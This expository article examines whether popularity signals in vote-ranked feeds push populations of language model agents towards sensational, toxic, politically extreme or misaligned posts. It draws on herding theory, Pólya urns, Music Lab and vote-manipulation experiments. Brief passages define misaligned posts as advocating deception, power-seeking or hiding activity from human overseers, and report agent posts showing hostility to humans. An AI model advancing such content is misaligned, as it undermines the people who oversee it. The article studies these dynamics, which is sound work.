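# How popularity signals amplify extreme content within populations of language model agents

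## How vote-ranked feeds work and what counts as extreme

On some social platforms, the accounts that post, vote and read belong to software agents that run on large language models. A timer wakes each agent, which reads the posts at the top of a feed, upvotes a few, perhaps writes one of its own, and goes idle. Its votes change the order of the feed, so the next agent to wake reads a slightly different page. Researchers have begun to ask whether many repetitions of this cycle push a population of agents towards extreme content, and which ways of ordering the feed would weaken any such push. Extreme content here means posts that are sensational, politically extreme, toxic or misaligned. A misaligned post advocates or assists conduct that the agent's developers trained it to avoid, such as deception or seeking power over people.

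### One turn of the loop

A language model by itself only continues text. An LLM agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it act. The program gives the model a prompt, and the model outputs a command, such as one to upvote a post. The program executes the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants that keep notes between sessions. OpenClaw's scheduler, the "heartbeat", starts a turn at regular intervals without a message from the owner.

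In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) put thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, and woke each one about every 20 minutes for a week with a short set of instructions. The agent had to check its notifications and answer comments on its own posts. Then it had to fetch the 25 newest posts, comment on three that interested it, upvote any it found interesting, follow authors it had upvoted several times, post if it had something to say, and save a record of the visit. Each agent had roughly 400 sessions, so one that followed the instructions exactly would have left about 1,200 comments.

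Agents of this kind receive the feed as text rather than viewing it on a screen. The program requests the feed from the platform and puts the reply, which is text with labelled fields, into the prompt. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), a comparison of Moltbook with early Reddit, reproduces one such reply. The reply contains the post's title and body, the number of upvotes (248), downvotes (none) and comments (2,273), and the author's follower count and "karma", the platform's reputation score for an account.

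A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the program must shorten the feed. The simulation in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) keeps the ten highest-scoring posts, attaches up to ten recent replies to each, and then drops the lowest-scoring entries until the feed fits within the limit. The model never receives the posts left out, so the agent cannot vote on them.

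### Popularity as a number and as a position

A popularity signal is any visible trace of earlier approval, such as an upvote count, a share count or a high place in a list. It can reach an agent as a number in the text or through the order of the text, and most feeds combine the two. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, separated them using a design from Music Lab, an earlier experiment on human listeners. Each agent saw 48 song titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Some agents saw how many recommendations each title already had, in a list shuffled separately for each agent. Others saw the same kind of counts in a list sorted from most to least recommended, and their prompt described this order. Any difference between these two groups comes from linking popularity to position.

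A post's position in the feed could affect even an agent that ignores votes, because a model's answer can depend on where information appears in the prompt. Agents can also receive vote counts when votes don't determine the order. The agents that Wilson and colleagues ran fetched their feed newest first, but Moltbook's response to such a request still includes the vote counts.

Hashemi and colleagues also ran a population that saw no counts and a shuffled list. This supplies the baseline for everything else. An item's independent appeal is the share of choices it wins when nobody can see what others chose:

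independent appeal of item *i* = recommendations for *i* ÷ recommendations for all items

An even split among 48 songs would give each about 2.1% of recommendations. If a song drew 120 of 2,000 recommendations with counts hidden, its independent appeal would be 6%. If it then drew 25% with counts visible, the extra 19 percentage points would come from the popularity signal or from chance, which is why the researchers ran several populations side by side. Independent appeal measures one population's taste, not quality, and a different model or different personas can produce a different baseline. Live platforms have no such baseline because agents there vote with the counts in view.

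What a vote means also depends on the agents' instructions. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) defines an upvote on Moltbook as an explicit positive preference, similar to a "like". But Wilson and colleagues told their agents to upvote what they found interesting. The prompt in *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulator that can run up to a million agents, suggests liking a post that is interesting or that the agent agrees with. Under either prompt, an agent could upvote an alarming post because it is interesting, even if the agent disagrees with it. Moltbook also discloses only vote totals, as Price and colleagues point out, so readers of the feed can't tell whether 200 upvotes came from one like-minded bloc or from agents that usually disagree.

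### The "hot" formula

A list in strict order of votes would soon freeze, with old posts at the top. Reddit therefore adds a term for recency, and Moltbook, as *Form Without Function* (2026) notes, took its votes, karma and score-ranked feeds from Reddit. Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, gives Reddit's "hot" score as

score = *s* × log₁₀(max(|*U* − *D*|, 1)) + *t* / 45,000

Here *U* and *D* are the upvotes and downvotes, and *s* is 1, 0 or −1 according to whether *U* − *D* is positive, zero or negative. *t* is the number of seconds from a fixed moment in December 2005 to when the post was made. Newer posts start with higher scores, and a post's score does not decay as it ages.

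Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post that goes up 12.5 hours after another starts one point ahead, and on a base-10 logarithm one point is worth a factor of ten in net votes. mitodl's *Sorting*, documentation that accompanies a copy of Reddit's code, states the rule in the same terms. Suppose one post goes up at 8:00 in the morning and another at 8:30 in the evening, and the evening post has 20 net votes. The morning post needs 200 to stay level with it. For other gaps the factor is 10 raised to the power (hours ÷ 12.5):

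| How much older the post is | Factor | Net votes it needs against a newer post with 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.2 | 25 |
| 5 hours | 2.5 | 51 |
| 12.5 hours | 10 | 200 |
| 25 hours | 100 | 2,000 |

The logarithm gives early votes more weight than later ones. Going from 1 net vote to 10 raises a post's score as much as going from 10 to 100, so a few agents who happen to be active soon after a post appears can raise it as much as dozens who vote later.

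Miller also objects to the use of the plain difference between upvotes and downvotes. The formula ranks a post with 600 upvotes and 500 downvotes equally with one that has 100 upvotes and no downvotes, so a divisive post can rank as high as a unanimously liked one if it draws enough votes. Miller derived a similar score from the assumption that readers gain from new posts they like and lose from new posts they dislike. That version divides the difference by the total number of votes plus two, which would put the contested post as far behind the unanimous one as if it were about 13 hours older.

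Simulations use different versions of this formula. Yang and colleagues attach the sign to the time term instead of the logarithm. This makes no difference for posts with more upvotes than downvotes, but a post with more downvotes than upvotes drops below every post with a positive balance, however old those posts are. In Miller's version, a balance of −10 lowers a post only as much as 12.5 hours of age. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) replace votes with comments and add random noise so that agents do not all see the same feed. Because a comment may be a furious rebuttal, theirs is an engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how much reaction of any kind they draw. Moltbook's own rule may differ from all of these, since the post with 248 upvotes in the reply above has a "hot score" of 0.

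### Four kinds of extreme content

"Extreme" covers four properties that researchers measure separately, and a post can have one without the others. A courteous essay in favour of abolishing elections is politically extreme but not toxic. Toxic posts can also be apolitical, such as an insult over a programming language. Calm advice on how to hide activity from a human overseer is misaligned but would pass most toxicity tests.

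Sensational posts exaggerate or dramatise to catch attention. To identify them, researchers mostly have human raters or a second language model grade each post against a written description. Some count emotional words instead, which takes less work but is less precise.

Researchers usually measure political extremity with a partisanship score, which places a post or its author on a scale from left to right. Human coders or a model may assign the score by reading the text, and for human users it can also be based on the accounts they follow. The further a post is from the middle of the scale, the more extreme it is. Measuring polarisation also requires looking at the spread of scores, because two camps can move apart while the average stays the same.

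Toxicity has the most settled method of measurement. A classifier trained on comments labelled by people scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely a reader is to find it rude or hateful. The researcher chooses the score above which a post counts as toxic, and that choice affects the share of toxic posts reported. A classifier trained on human comments may also misjudge text written by agents, so it is worth checking a sample by hand.

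Misaligned content is the hardest to define, and here too researchers use model labels with human review. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) shows how much the labels depend on definitions. It sorts Moltbook posts into benign, toxic, manipulative and malicious, and assigns a post that fits several classes to the most severe one. Reviewers checked about 400 posts by hand and disagreed with the model most often over "manipulative"; a security specialist separately examined the posts the model had flagged as malicious. None of the classes matches misaligned content exactly, since scams and password theft count as malicious, while hostility to humans and demands for obedience count as manipulative. The labels also don't show whether an agent or a person wrote a post, because people can post on Moltbook through agent accounts.

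### What must hold for votes to drive a population towards extremes

Popularity signals amplify extreme content only if visible votes change later votes, extreme posts have some advantage in winning votes, and agents write more of what earned votes.

Votes can influence later votes even if agents do not defer to the majority. Agents that read only the top of a vote-ranked feed can vote only on the posts there, so earlier votes affect later ones almost by construction. Whether agents also herd, choosing a post because others chose it, is a separate question, which the contrast between vote counts and feed positions helps to answer.

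Herding alone does not show that extreme content has an advantage. Agents might prefer extreme posts even when they see no vote counts. Extreme posts might also attract more attention. If agents choose what to read by title, as the song-pickers did, a startling title could bring a post more readers and so more chances of a vote. If extreme posts have neither advantage, the feedback loop amplifies whichever posts get ahead early, and mild posts get ahead as easily as extreme ones.

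The loop doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set during training), so any change in what agents write has to come from the text they are given. The feed shows the agent successful posts, which serve as examples. Roytburg and Ippolito also open each turn with a recap of the agent's recent activity and the replies it drew. The agents in *OASIS* keep a memory of their past actions, their reasons for them, and the likes on posts they have seen.

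Some invented numbers show how the conditions combine. Suppose that agents left to themselves write one extreme post in ten, and that votes make an extreme post nine times as likely as an ordinary one to reach the top of the feed, which is the part agents read. Half of what they read is then extreme. Suppose also that half of their new posts copy the mix they have just read and the other half stay at the original rate of one in ten. The extreme share of new posts rises to 30% in the next round and eventually settles at 50%, with extreme posts making up 90% of the top of the feed. Without the nine-to-one advantage, both shares stay at 10%.

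If the advantage remains and the copying stops, agents keep writing one extreme post in ten, but half of what they read is still extreme. A feed can therefore raise exposure without changing what the population writes, and a count of new posts would not show the increase. Exposure can also matter beyond the platform. In the version of OpenClaw that Zhang and colleagues examined, the heartbeat runs in the same session as the owner's conversations, so a post that an agent reads in the background stays in the text it uses when it later answers its owner. The agent may also copy the post into its long-term notes.

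## Models of herding and why they do not by themselves favour extremes

Economists and mathematicians modelled how visible choices influence later ones long before language models existed. In the simplest models, choosers have no preference for extreme content, so any drift towards extremes would have to come from herding itself. Herding in these models produces popular mistakes and very unequal outcomes, but it does not cause a drift towards extremes. That drift appears only with further assumptions, some of which can just as easily push towards mild content.

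### Information cascades

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 diners who choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each diner also has a private tip, all tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B. The one diner with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner infers that tip, which cancels her own tip for B, so she relies on the 51% chance and goes to A as well. She would have gone to A with either tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 end up at A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

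Nobody in this story reasons badly or wants to conform. The damage occurs because the second diner, by ignoring her own tip, withholds it from everyone behind her. Banerjee calls this a "herd externality". Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently built a similar model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their terms, a chooser is in an informational cascade when its action no longer depends on its private signal.

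A worked example shows how often such herds go wrong. Agents choose in turn between two posts, one of which is better. Each agent's private judgement is correct 70% of the time, and the agents err independently. They see earlier choices but not the judgements behind them. An agent that finds the evidence evenly balanced follows its own judgement, as Banerjee also assumes.

1. The first agent has only its own judgement and follows it.
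2. The second agent follows its own judgement too. If it disagrees with the first, the evidence is balanced and the tie rule applies. Both choices therefore reveal the judgements behind them.
3. Both agents are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. In the remaining 42% of cases they split.
4. After a split the two judgements cancel, and the third agent starts afresh.
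5. If the first two agree, one post leads by two. A third agent that privately prefers the other post has two judgements against its one, so the leading post is still better with probability 70%. It joins the lead, its choice reveals nothing, and every later agent does the same.

A herd begins only when a pair agrees, so the chance that it settles on the worse post is

0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 16%

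Herds also form fast. The chance that ten agents have chosen without starting one is 0.42⁵, or about 1.3%.

An agent on its own would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching others helps. Pooling judgements would help far more, since the majority of 101 pooled judgements would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Bikhchandani and colleagues let an undecided chooser toss a coin, which raises the share of wrong herds to about 25%, because the second agent's agreement with the first may then be luck.

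The calculation is the same for both posts. If one is extreme and the other mild, agents are as likely to herd mistakenly on the mild post when the extreme one is better as they are to herd on the extreme post when the mild one is better. Herding exaggerates whichever way the agents already lean, so it works against a minority taste. If each agent would choose the extreme post 30% of the time on its own, the agents would herd on it in only 16% of runs. If each would choose it 70% of the time, they would herd on it in 84% of runs.

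This result depends on choices revealing little private information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the theory, explains that cascades usually fail to form when people can choose on a continuous scale, because each small adjustment reveals some of what they know. An upvote is about as coarse as an action can be. Comments that give reasons reveal more, so agents that read each other's arguments should waste less of what they know. Cascades are also fragile because they rest on a lead of about two judgements, so one new piece of public evidence can end a cascade even after thousands have joined it.

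Language models do not weigh evidence as the ideal chooser does. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers. When the clue and the advice cancelled out, the models followed their own clue 61% of the time if each source was 70% accurate, but only 40% of the time if each was 55% accurate. In the worked example, the 61% rate would put the share of wrong herds at about 23%. At 55% accuracy, the models gave each adviser a weight of about 1.55 and their own clue 0.81, whereas the ideal chooser would give every source a weight of 1. Agents may therefore rely on vote counts most when their information is least reliable. This evidence is only suggestive, because each accuracy level came with a different story (a legal case, a medical diagnosis or an investment), and the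 subject may explain part of the difference.

### Vote counts as a Pólya urn

Cascade theory models agents who are trying to choose correctly. Pólya's urn is a simpler model that leaves out their reasoning and keeps only the feedback. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If each colour is a post and each ball a vote, every new voter picks a post with probability equal to its current share of the votes. A post with more votes is therefore more likely to receive the next one, which is the simplest form of cumulative advantage.

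Suppose a post has *R* of the *N* votes so far. It wins the next one with probability *R*/*N*, so its expected share after that vote is

(*R*/*N*) × (*R* + 1)/(*N* + 1) + (1 − *R*/*N*) × *R*/(*N* + 1) = *R*/*N*

By the same calculation, the expected share never changes, which makes the process a martingale. The actual share does change, and early votes change it most. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) shows that the share settles at a random value in every run. Starting from one ball of each colour, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so in one run out of five, one of two equally appealing posts ends up with at least 90% of the votes. Starting with more votes on each post narrows the range. If both begin with ten, about 95% of final shares lie between 29% and 71%.

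If ten posts are equally appealing and one of them is extreme, the extreme post finishes first in a tenth of populations and averages a tenth of the votes. Reinforcement alone therefore makes the outcome unpredictable without favouring any post on average. Someone who saw only a population in which the extreme post won by a wide margin could easily conclude that the system favoured it.

A small change makes the basic urn self-correcting. Pemantle describes Friedman's urn, in which each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Even if a draw adds 1,000 balls of its own colour and one of the other, the shares eventually return to 50%. Voters who ignore the counts have a similar effect on a platform. If one voter in ten chooses by independent appeal and the rest follow the vote shares, the vote shares eventually come to match independent appeal. This happens very slowly, because the expected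 gap halves only when the total number of votes has grown about a thousandfold, and most posts would drop out of a feed long before that.

### What gives reinforcement a direction

The urn acquires a direction if one post has a lasting edge in appeal. Let voters be 1.1 times as likely to choose the extreme post as a mild one with the same number of votes. With counts hidden, the extreme post would get 52.4% of the votes, however many agents voted. With counts visible, each vote that the edge brings attracts further votes, and the ratio of extreme to mild votes grows roughly as the mild post's vote count raised to the power 0.1. From one vote each, this gives:

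| Total votes | Typical share of the extreme post | Runs in which it leads |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | 77% | 78% |

The extreme post's share would eventually approach 100%, but a typical run would need about 35 billion votes to reach 90%. Over the life of one post, luck in the first few votes can easily outweigh a 10% edge. The edge could matter more for a kind of post than for a single post, because agents that imitate successful posts pass the advantage on to new ones.

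Vote counts may also influence agents more than proportionally. In Pemantle's example, each new ball added to an urn takes the majority colour of three balls drawn at random. A colour with 60% of the balls is then added 65% of the time, a colour with 10% is added less than 3% of the time, and one colour's share always approaches 100% in the long run. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) states the related result that if a colour's weight in the draw grows fast enough with its count, for instance as the square of the count, eventually only one colour is drawn.

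A steep response to popularity favours whatever is ahead, whether extreme or mild. It hurts extreme content that starts with a tenth of the votes and helps extreme content that already has more than half. It also leaves less time for an edge in appeal to matter. If a post's pull grows as the square of its vote count, a post with a 10% edge wins only about 54.5% of contests from an equal start, because one post usually becomes unbeatable within the first few votes. If pull grew in proportion to the count, the post with the same edge would eventually win every time.

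Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured such a response in a small open model, Mistral 7B. Their prompt described a user who wants to maximise engagement and said how many of the accounts the user followed had shared a political post. For each combination of numbers, the model answered 200 times whether it would share the post too. It almost never shared when few contacts had done so and almost always when all had, as in the majority urn. But its answers also depended on the number of contacts, even when the same proportion had shared. The model shared at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had shared, and between 20% and 94%, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. De Marzo and colleagues had likewise found that group size changes how strongly language models follow a majority.

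The content of the post mattered most when the social signal was weak. When one of three contacts shared a post, the model shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. On a sparse network of 1,000 agents, the gun post could spread from 1.6% of the agents to about 73%, while the reach of the others grew only gradually with the number of initial sharers. Stronger wording did not help in the closest comparison, where "Migration must be stopped" generally needed more sharing contacts than "Migration must be limited". Four posts and one model are too few to establish a rule, but they show that the more extreme message is not always the more appealing one.

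Divisive posts can gain even if they are no more appealing on average than mild ones, provided that early reactions to them vary more. Suppose ten agents read each new post, and each upvotes a mild post with probability 50%. A divisive post appeals to one camp and repels the other, and the ten agents active at the time mostly belong to the same camp. Half the time, all ten therefore have an 80% chance of upvoting it, and half the time they all have a 20% chance. Both kinds of post average five upvotes, but a mild post gets eight or more only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for a divisive one. If one post in ten is divisive, divisive posts make up about 41% of those with at least eight early upvotes.

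Divisive posts are equally common among the early failures, but a vote-ranked feed shows the next readers only the successes. The example depends on like-minded agents arriving together. If each reader came independently from either camp with equal probability, the two kinds of post would have the same spread of early votes, and the divisive ones would have no advantage.

### The few-get-richer effect

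A ranking can also favour a kind of content because few items of that kind exist. Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019), in *The Few-get-richer*, model a list of items in two classes, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news sources, with the most clicked item at the top. Users arrive one at a time and click once. Some prefer one class, some prefer the other, and the rest are indifferent. The chance that a user clicks an item is proportional to

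(preference for its class ÷ number of items in the class) × β^(places from the bottom)

where β is greater than 1, so an item one place higher is β times as likely to attract the click, other things equal.

The result arises because the probability of clicking on a class is divided among its sources. If there are 3 left-leaning and 17 right-leaning sources, a user who is equally likely to choose either class would, without a ranking, click each left-leaning source with probability 17% and each right-leaning one with probability 3%. The left-leaning sources therefore rise in the ranking, and their higher position attracts clicks from indifferent users. With enough users, a small class can draw more total clicks than it would if it had many more sources.

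"Few" refers to the number of items, and many users may want them. The effect does not require extreme content, since a few mild posts in a mostly angry feed would benefit in the same way. The proof covers only the case in which nearly all users are indifferent, and it assumes that they split evenly between classes rather than between items. An agent that picked at random from 20 titles would choose one of three rare ones 15% of the time, not half the time as the proof assumes. Users with firm preferences can still produce the effect, because those who want the rare class have only a few items to choose from.

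To test the model, the researchers asked 786 people to pick one of 20 pictures of cats and dogs from a list that started with the dogs at the bottom. In half of the groups the list reordered itself by clicks:

| Dog pictures among the 20 | Share of clicks on dogs, fixed order | Share of clicks on dogs, order by clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 71% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 17 | 44% | 53% |

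Under the popularity ranking, three dog pictures together drew more clicks than seventeen did. This comparison is weak because each condition was run only once, with about 100 people, and the urn shows that single runs can vary widely. Dog lovers also outnumbered cat lovers by 55% to 30% overall and were especially common in the reordered group with eight dog pictures, which may explain why the dogs' share of clicks was highest there. When Germano and colleagues estimated the model's parameters from the clicks and simulated groups with identical tastes, the dogs' share fell steadily from 75% with three pictures to 47% with seventeen.

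On a platform where agents write the posts, the effect would tend to limit itself. If agents copied the rare kind of post that succeeded, that kind would become more common, and its supporters would split their votes among more posts.

### When the choosers share one model

Hashemi and colleagues used both 1992 papers as background for their tests of herding in language model agents. Agents that all run on the same model fit some of the theory's assumptions better than people do, but fit others much worse.

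The urn model assumes only that each choice depends on what the agent sees and on a new random draw. Copies of a language model fit this assumption well, because the program usually samples each answer at random and an agent without memory responds only to its prompt. Baumann and Starnini replaced their agents with random draws from the measured responses and closely reproduced the cascades of the full simulation, but only when they measured the responses separately for each number of contacts.

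Cascade theory also assumes that the agents' private judgements err independently. Copies of one model share training data and therefore many mistakes. In the extreme case, every copy reaches the same judgement about a post, so the population is unanimous without any herding. If the model is right 70% of the time, the whole population is wrong 30% of the time. An agent that treated two upvotes from such copies as independent judgements would be 84% confident in the leading post, when it should be 70% confident. The more the voters' errors overlap, the fewer independent judgements a vote count represents.

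Shared judgement and herding both produce lopsided votes, but we can distinguish them by comparing parallel populations. If agents judge posts alike, the same post should win in every population, even when vote counts are hidden. If agents herd, chance differences in early votes should lead to different winners across populations, and votes should be less lopsided when the counts are hidden.

The assumption of a lasting edge fits copies of one model well. If the model slightly prefers dramatic titles, every agent shares that preference, and no opposing group cancels it out. The same holds for a slight aversion. Training may have made models averse to misaligned posts, and reinforcement would compound that disadvantage just as it would an advantage.

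The few-get-richer effect and the example of divisive posts both rely on groups with opposed tastes, so they fit a population of model copies with similar instructions less well. Such a population may have no opposed groups, in which case a post that repels one agent will repel most of them. Different personas, owners' instructions or underlying models could create opposed groups, but only if they change how agents vote as well as how they write.

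## Experiments with people on popularity counts and success

The urn model predicts that equally appealing items will get very different shares of the vote in different runs. Observing a single real market cannot confirm this, because nobody can rerun it from the start. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several separate markets on a website called Music Lab. Separate groups of people chose from the same songs, and each group saw only its own members' choices.

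### Music Lab

The site offered 48 songs by little-known bands. The researchers left out bands that toured widely or had many visitors to their web page, and showed the remaining list to a student-radio DJ and a music editor, who recognised none of the names. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website popular with teenagers. They saw a menu of bands and titles, clicked on a song to hear it, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it for free. A download counted as a vote for the song.

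The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. They randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent world, where nobody saw what others had downloaded. The rest went to eight influence worlds of about 700 people each, where each song appeared next to its download count in that world. All counts started at zero. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a three-column grid, shuffled for each person. In experiment 2, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the influence worlds and a random order in the independent world.

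A song's share is its downloads divided by all downloads in its world. The researchers measured inequality between songs with the Gini coefficient:

Gini = average difference in share between two randomly chosen songs ÷ (2 × average share)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all songs have the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song gets all the downloads. To measure unpredictability, the researchers calculated the gap between a song's shares in two influence worlds, averaged it over all 28 pairs of those worlds, and then averaged the results across songs. If there were only three worlds and a song had shares of 2%, 5% and 11%, the gaps would be 3, 6 and 9 percentage points, so its unpredictability would be 6 points. Shares vary somewhat by chance even without influence, so the researchers measured this variation by repeatedly splitting the independent world into random halves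 and comparing them.

Success was more unequal in all sixteen influence worlds than in the independent ones. Hashemi and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment with language models, recalculated the human figures from the original data. The Gini coefficient was about 0.19 with counts hidden, and visible counts raised it by 0.15 in experiment 1 and 0.31 in experiment 2. Unpredictability also rose in both experiments, more so in the second.

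In the same recalculation, independent appeal still accounted for about 55% of the variation in songs' shares in the influence worlds in experiment 1 and 31% in experiment 2 (correlations of 0.74 and 0.56). The choices of a world's first 30 participants predicted later participants' choices poorly in experiment 1 (a correlation of 0.32) but well in experiment 2 (0.72).

Differences between the two experiments are harder to interpret than differences within each, because experiment 2 changed the layout as well as the order, and 74% of its participants were female, compared with 36% in experiment 1. Salganik and colleagues doubt that the different audience mattered much, but the position of songs probably did. Hashemi and colleagues found that people in the independent world of experiment 2 favoured songs near the top of the list even though the order was random. Some of the extra inequality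 would therefore have appeared even if participants had ignored the counts.

### Why middling songs could land anywhere

The best songs, as judged by participants in the independent world, never did very badly, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The two steps of the task may explain this pattern. Participants listened to fewer than four songs on average, so the counts could strongly affect which songs they heard. But they decided whether to download a song after hearing it, when their own taste had more influence. Listeners were also more likely to download songs with higher average ratings.

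Suppose 60% of the people who hear song A download it, while 20% of the people who hear song B download that one. Song B then needs three times as many listeners to match song A's downloads, and an early lead will seldom bring it that many. If the rates are 41% and 39%, the weaker song needs only 5% more listeners, so a few lucky downloads at the start can decide which song gets more downloads overall.

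Rank was hardest to predict for middling songs, but the best songs had the least predictable market share. A very appealing song could be modestly successful in one world and dominant in another, whereas an unappealing song's share stayed small. Knowing which songs people like therefore makes it possible to predict fairly well which will finish near the top, but only poorly how much of the market each will take.

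### False counts and false votes

In Music Lab, the early leads arose on their own, and the better songs often had them. Salganik and Watts (2008) created false leads in a sequel, *Leading the Herd Astray*. They let download counts build up in two worlds and then inverted them. The most popular song swapped counts and list positions with the least popular, the second most popular with the 47th, and so on. New downloads then added to these false counts.

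Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the results. The inversion produced 24 pairs of songs with swapped counts, and in 20 of them it put the less appealing song ahead. The false counts led people to download those songs more often than their appeal warranted. Yet the false lead shrank in all 20 pairs in both worlds, and in most pairs the better song got more downloads after the swap than its rival. Among the later half of participants, even the song that had been moved from first place to last got more downloads than the song that had taken its place, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended before the better songs had fully caught up.

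Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested the effect of a single false vote. Working with a news site similar to Reddit, they randomly gave 101,281 new comments one upvote, one downvote or no vote over five months. The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final score was 25% higher on average. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, such comments were also 30% more likely to reach a very high score. These increases are relative, so if 5% of first viewers upvoted an untreated comment, about 6.6% would upvote one with a false upvote.

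The false downvote had no such lasting effect. It attracted further downvotes, but also upvotes from people who apparently wanted to correct it. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, the net effect on the final score was slightly positive but not statistically significant. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind Music Lab, suggested that the site's users may have been generous voters, in which case the asymmetry might not appear elsewhere. If it does, posts that draw erratic early votes would benefit, because early upvotes would raise their final scores while early downvotes would have little lasting effect.

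A false upvote could raise scores by changing people's opinions or by attracting a different mix of voters. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team separated these effects by following the same users over time. False upvotes and false downvotes both led more people to vote, but the researchers found little sign that they attracted one type of voter more than another. However, the proportion of upvotes changed within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect came from changed opinions, which is herding in the strict sense.

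Herding also varied by subject, appearing under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Nobody has explained this pattern. The economist Matthew Jackson asked whether subjective or emotional topics encourage herding, but the experiment could not show whether they do. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) extends the method from comments to posts, where a random positive vote raised the final rating by 11%.

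### Small head starts in the field

Van de Rijt, Kang, Restivo and Patil (2014) gave randomly chosen users a head start on four websites where success meant more than receiving votes. Healy's *Success Breeds Success up to a Point* (2014) quotes their results. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the researchers donated to 100 of 200 unfunded projects. 70% of the projects they supported attracted another donor, compared with 39% of the rest. On the product review site Epinions, a single "very helpful" rating raised the average number of later positive ratings over two weeks from 11.4 to 14.9. Wikipedia editors who received an award from the researchers later received more awards from other editors.

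On the fourth site, the petition platform Change.org, adding a dozen signatures had no significant effect. In *Success Breeds Success in Collective Political Behavior*, Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) repeated that test with 400 closely matched political petitions and a wider range of numbers of added signatures. Petitions given more signatures at the start gained more later, but the effect was small.

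Larger head starts added surprisingly little. In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32% of projects that received no donation from the researchers attracted other donors, compared with 74% of those that received one and 87% of those that received four. The difference between one and four was not statistically significant. In the basic urn, four donations would bring four times as many later donations as one, but the actual ratio was 1.91. The researchers' donations also did not change how many projects reached their funding goal. On Epinions, reviews with four initial ratings received slightly fewer later ratings than reviews with one.

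These experiments show luck producing different outcomes for items of similar merit. The researchers gave ratings only to reviews they judged very helpful, and awards only to editors among the most productive 1%. In *On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success*, Yong (2014) also reports Watts's caution that such systems are simple compared with careers or financial markets, where nobody can hand out head starts at random.

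### When popularity corrects itself

Van de Rijt's reanalysis asks whether a worse option can keep a lead that it gained by luck. It can do so only if

chance that the next person chooses it ≥ its share of the choices so far

The basic urn, where the two are always equal, is exactly on this boundary. In the experiments that van de Rijt reviewed, people fell below it. In one direct test of cascade theory, participants drew a coloured ball from one of two urns and guessed which urn it came from, after seeing everyone's earlier guesses. When about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of participants guessed wrong too, and when about 64% were wrong, 57% did. Ideal choosers would have copied a clear majority. These people trusted their own ball more than they should have, so their guesses passed on information that a cascade would have hidden.

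Van de Rijt illustrates the effect with an option that 15% of people would choose on their own but 95% of early choosers happened to pick. If people give equal weight to their own taste and the count, 55% of the next group choose it. If the two groups are the same size, the option's overall share falls to 75%, so only 45% of the following group choose it, and the share keeps falling. With this equal weighting, the gap between popularity and appeal halves each time the number of votes quadruples. In the earlier example, where nine voters in ten followed the counts, halving the gap took a thousandfold increase in votes.

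Van de Rijt looked for self-correction in the original Music Lab data by splitting each influence world's downloads into an earlier and a later half, then correlating each half's ranking of the songs with the ranking in the independent world. The benchmark in the table shows how high the correlation would be if nobody had seen any counts. It comes from random samples of the independent downloads, each about as large as half an influence world's downloads.

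| | Earlier half | Later half |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, average of influence worlds | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Experiment 1, benchmark | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 2, average of influence worlds | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Experiment 2, benchmark | 0.83 | 0.75 |

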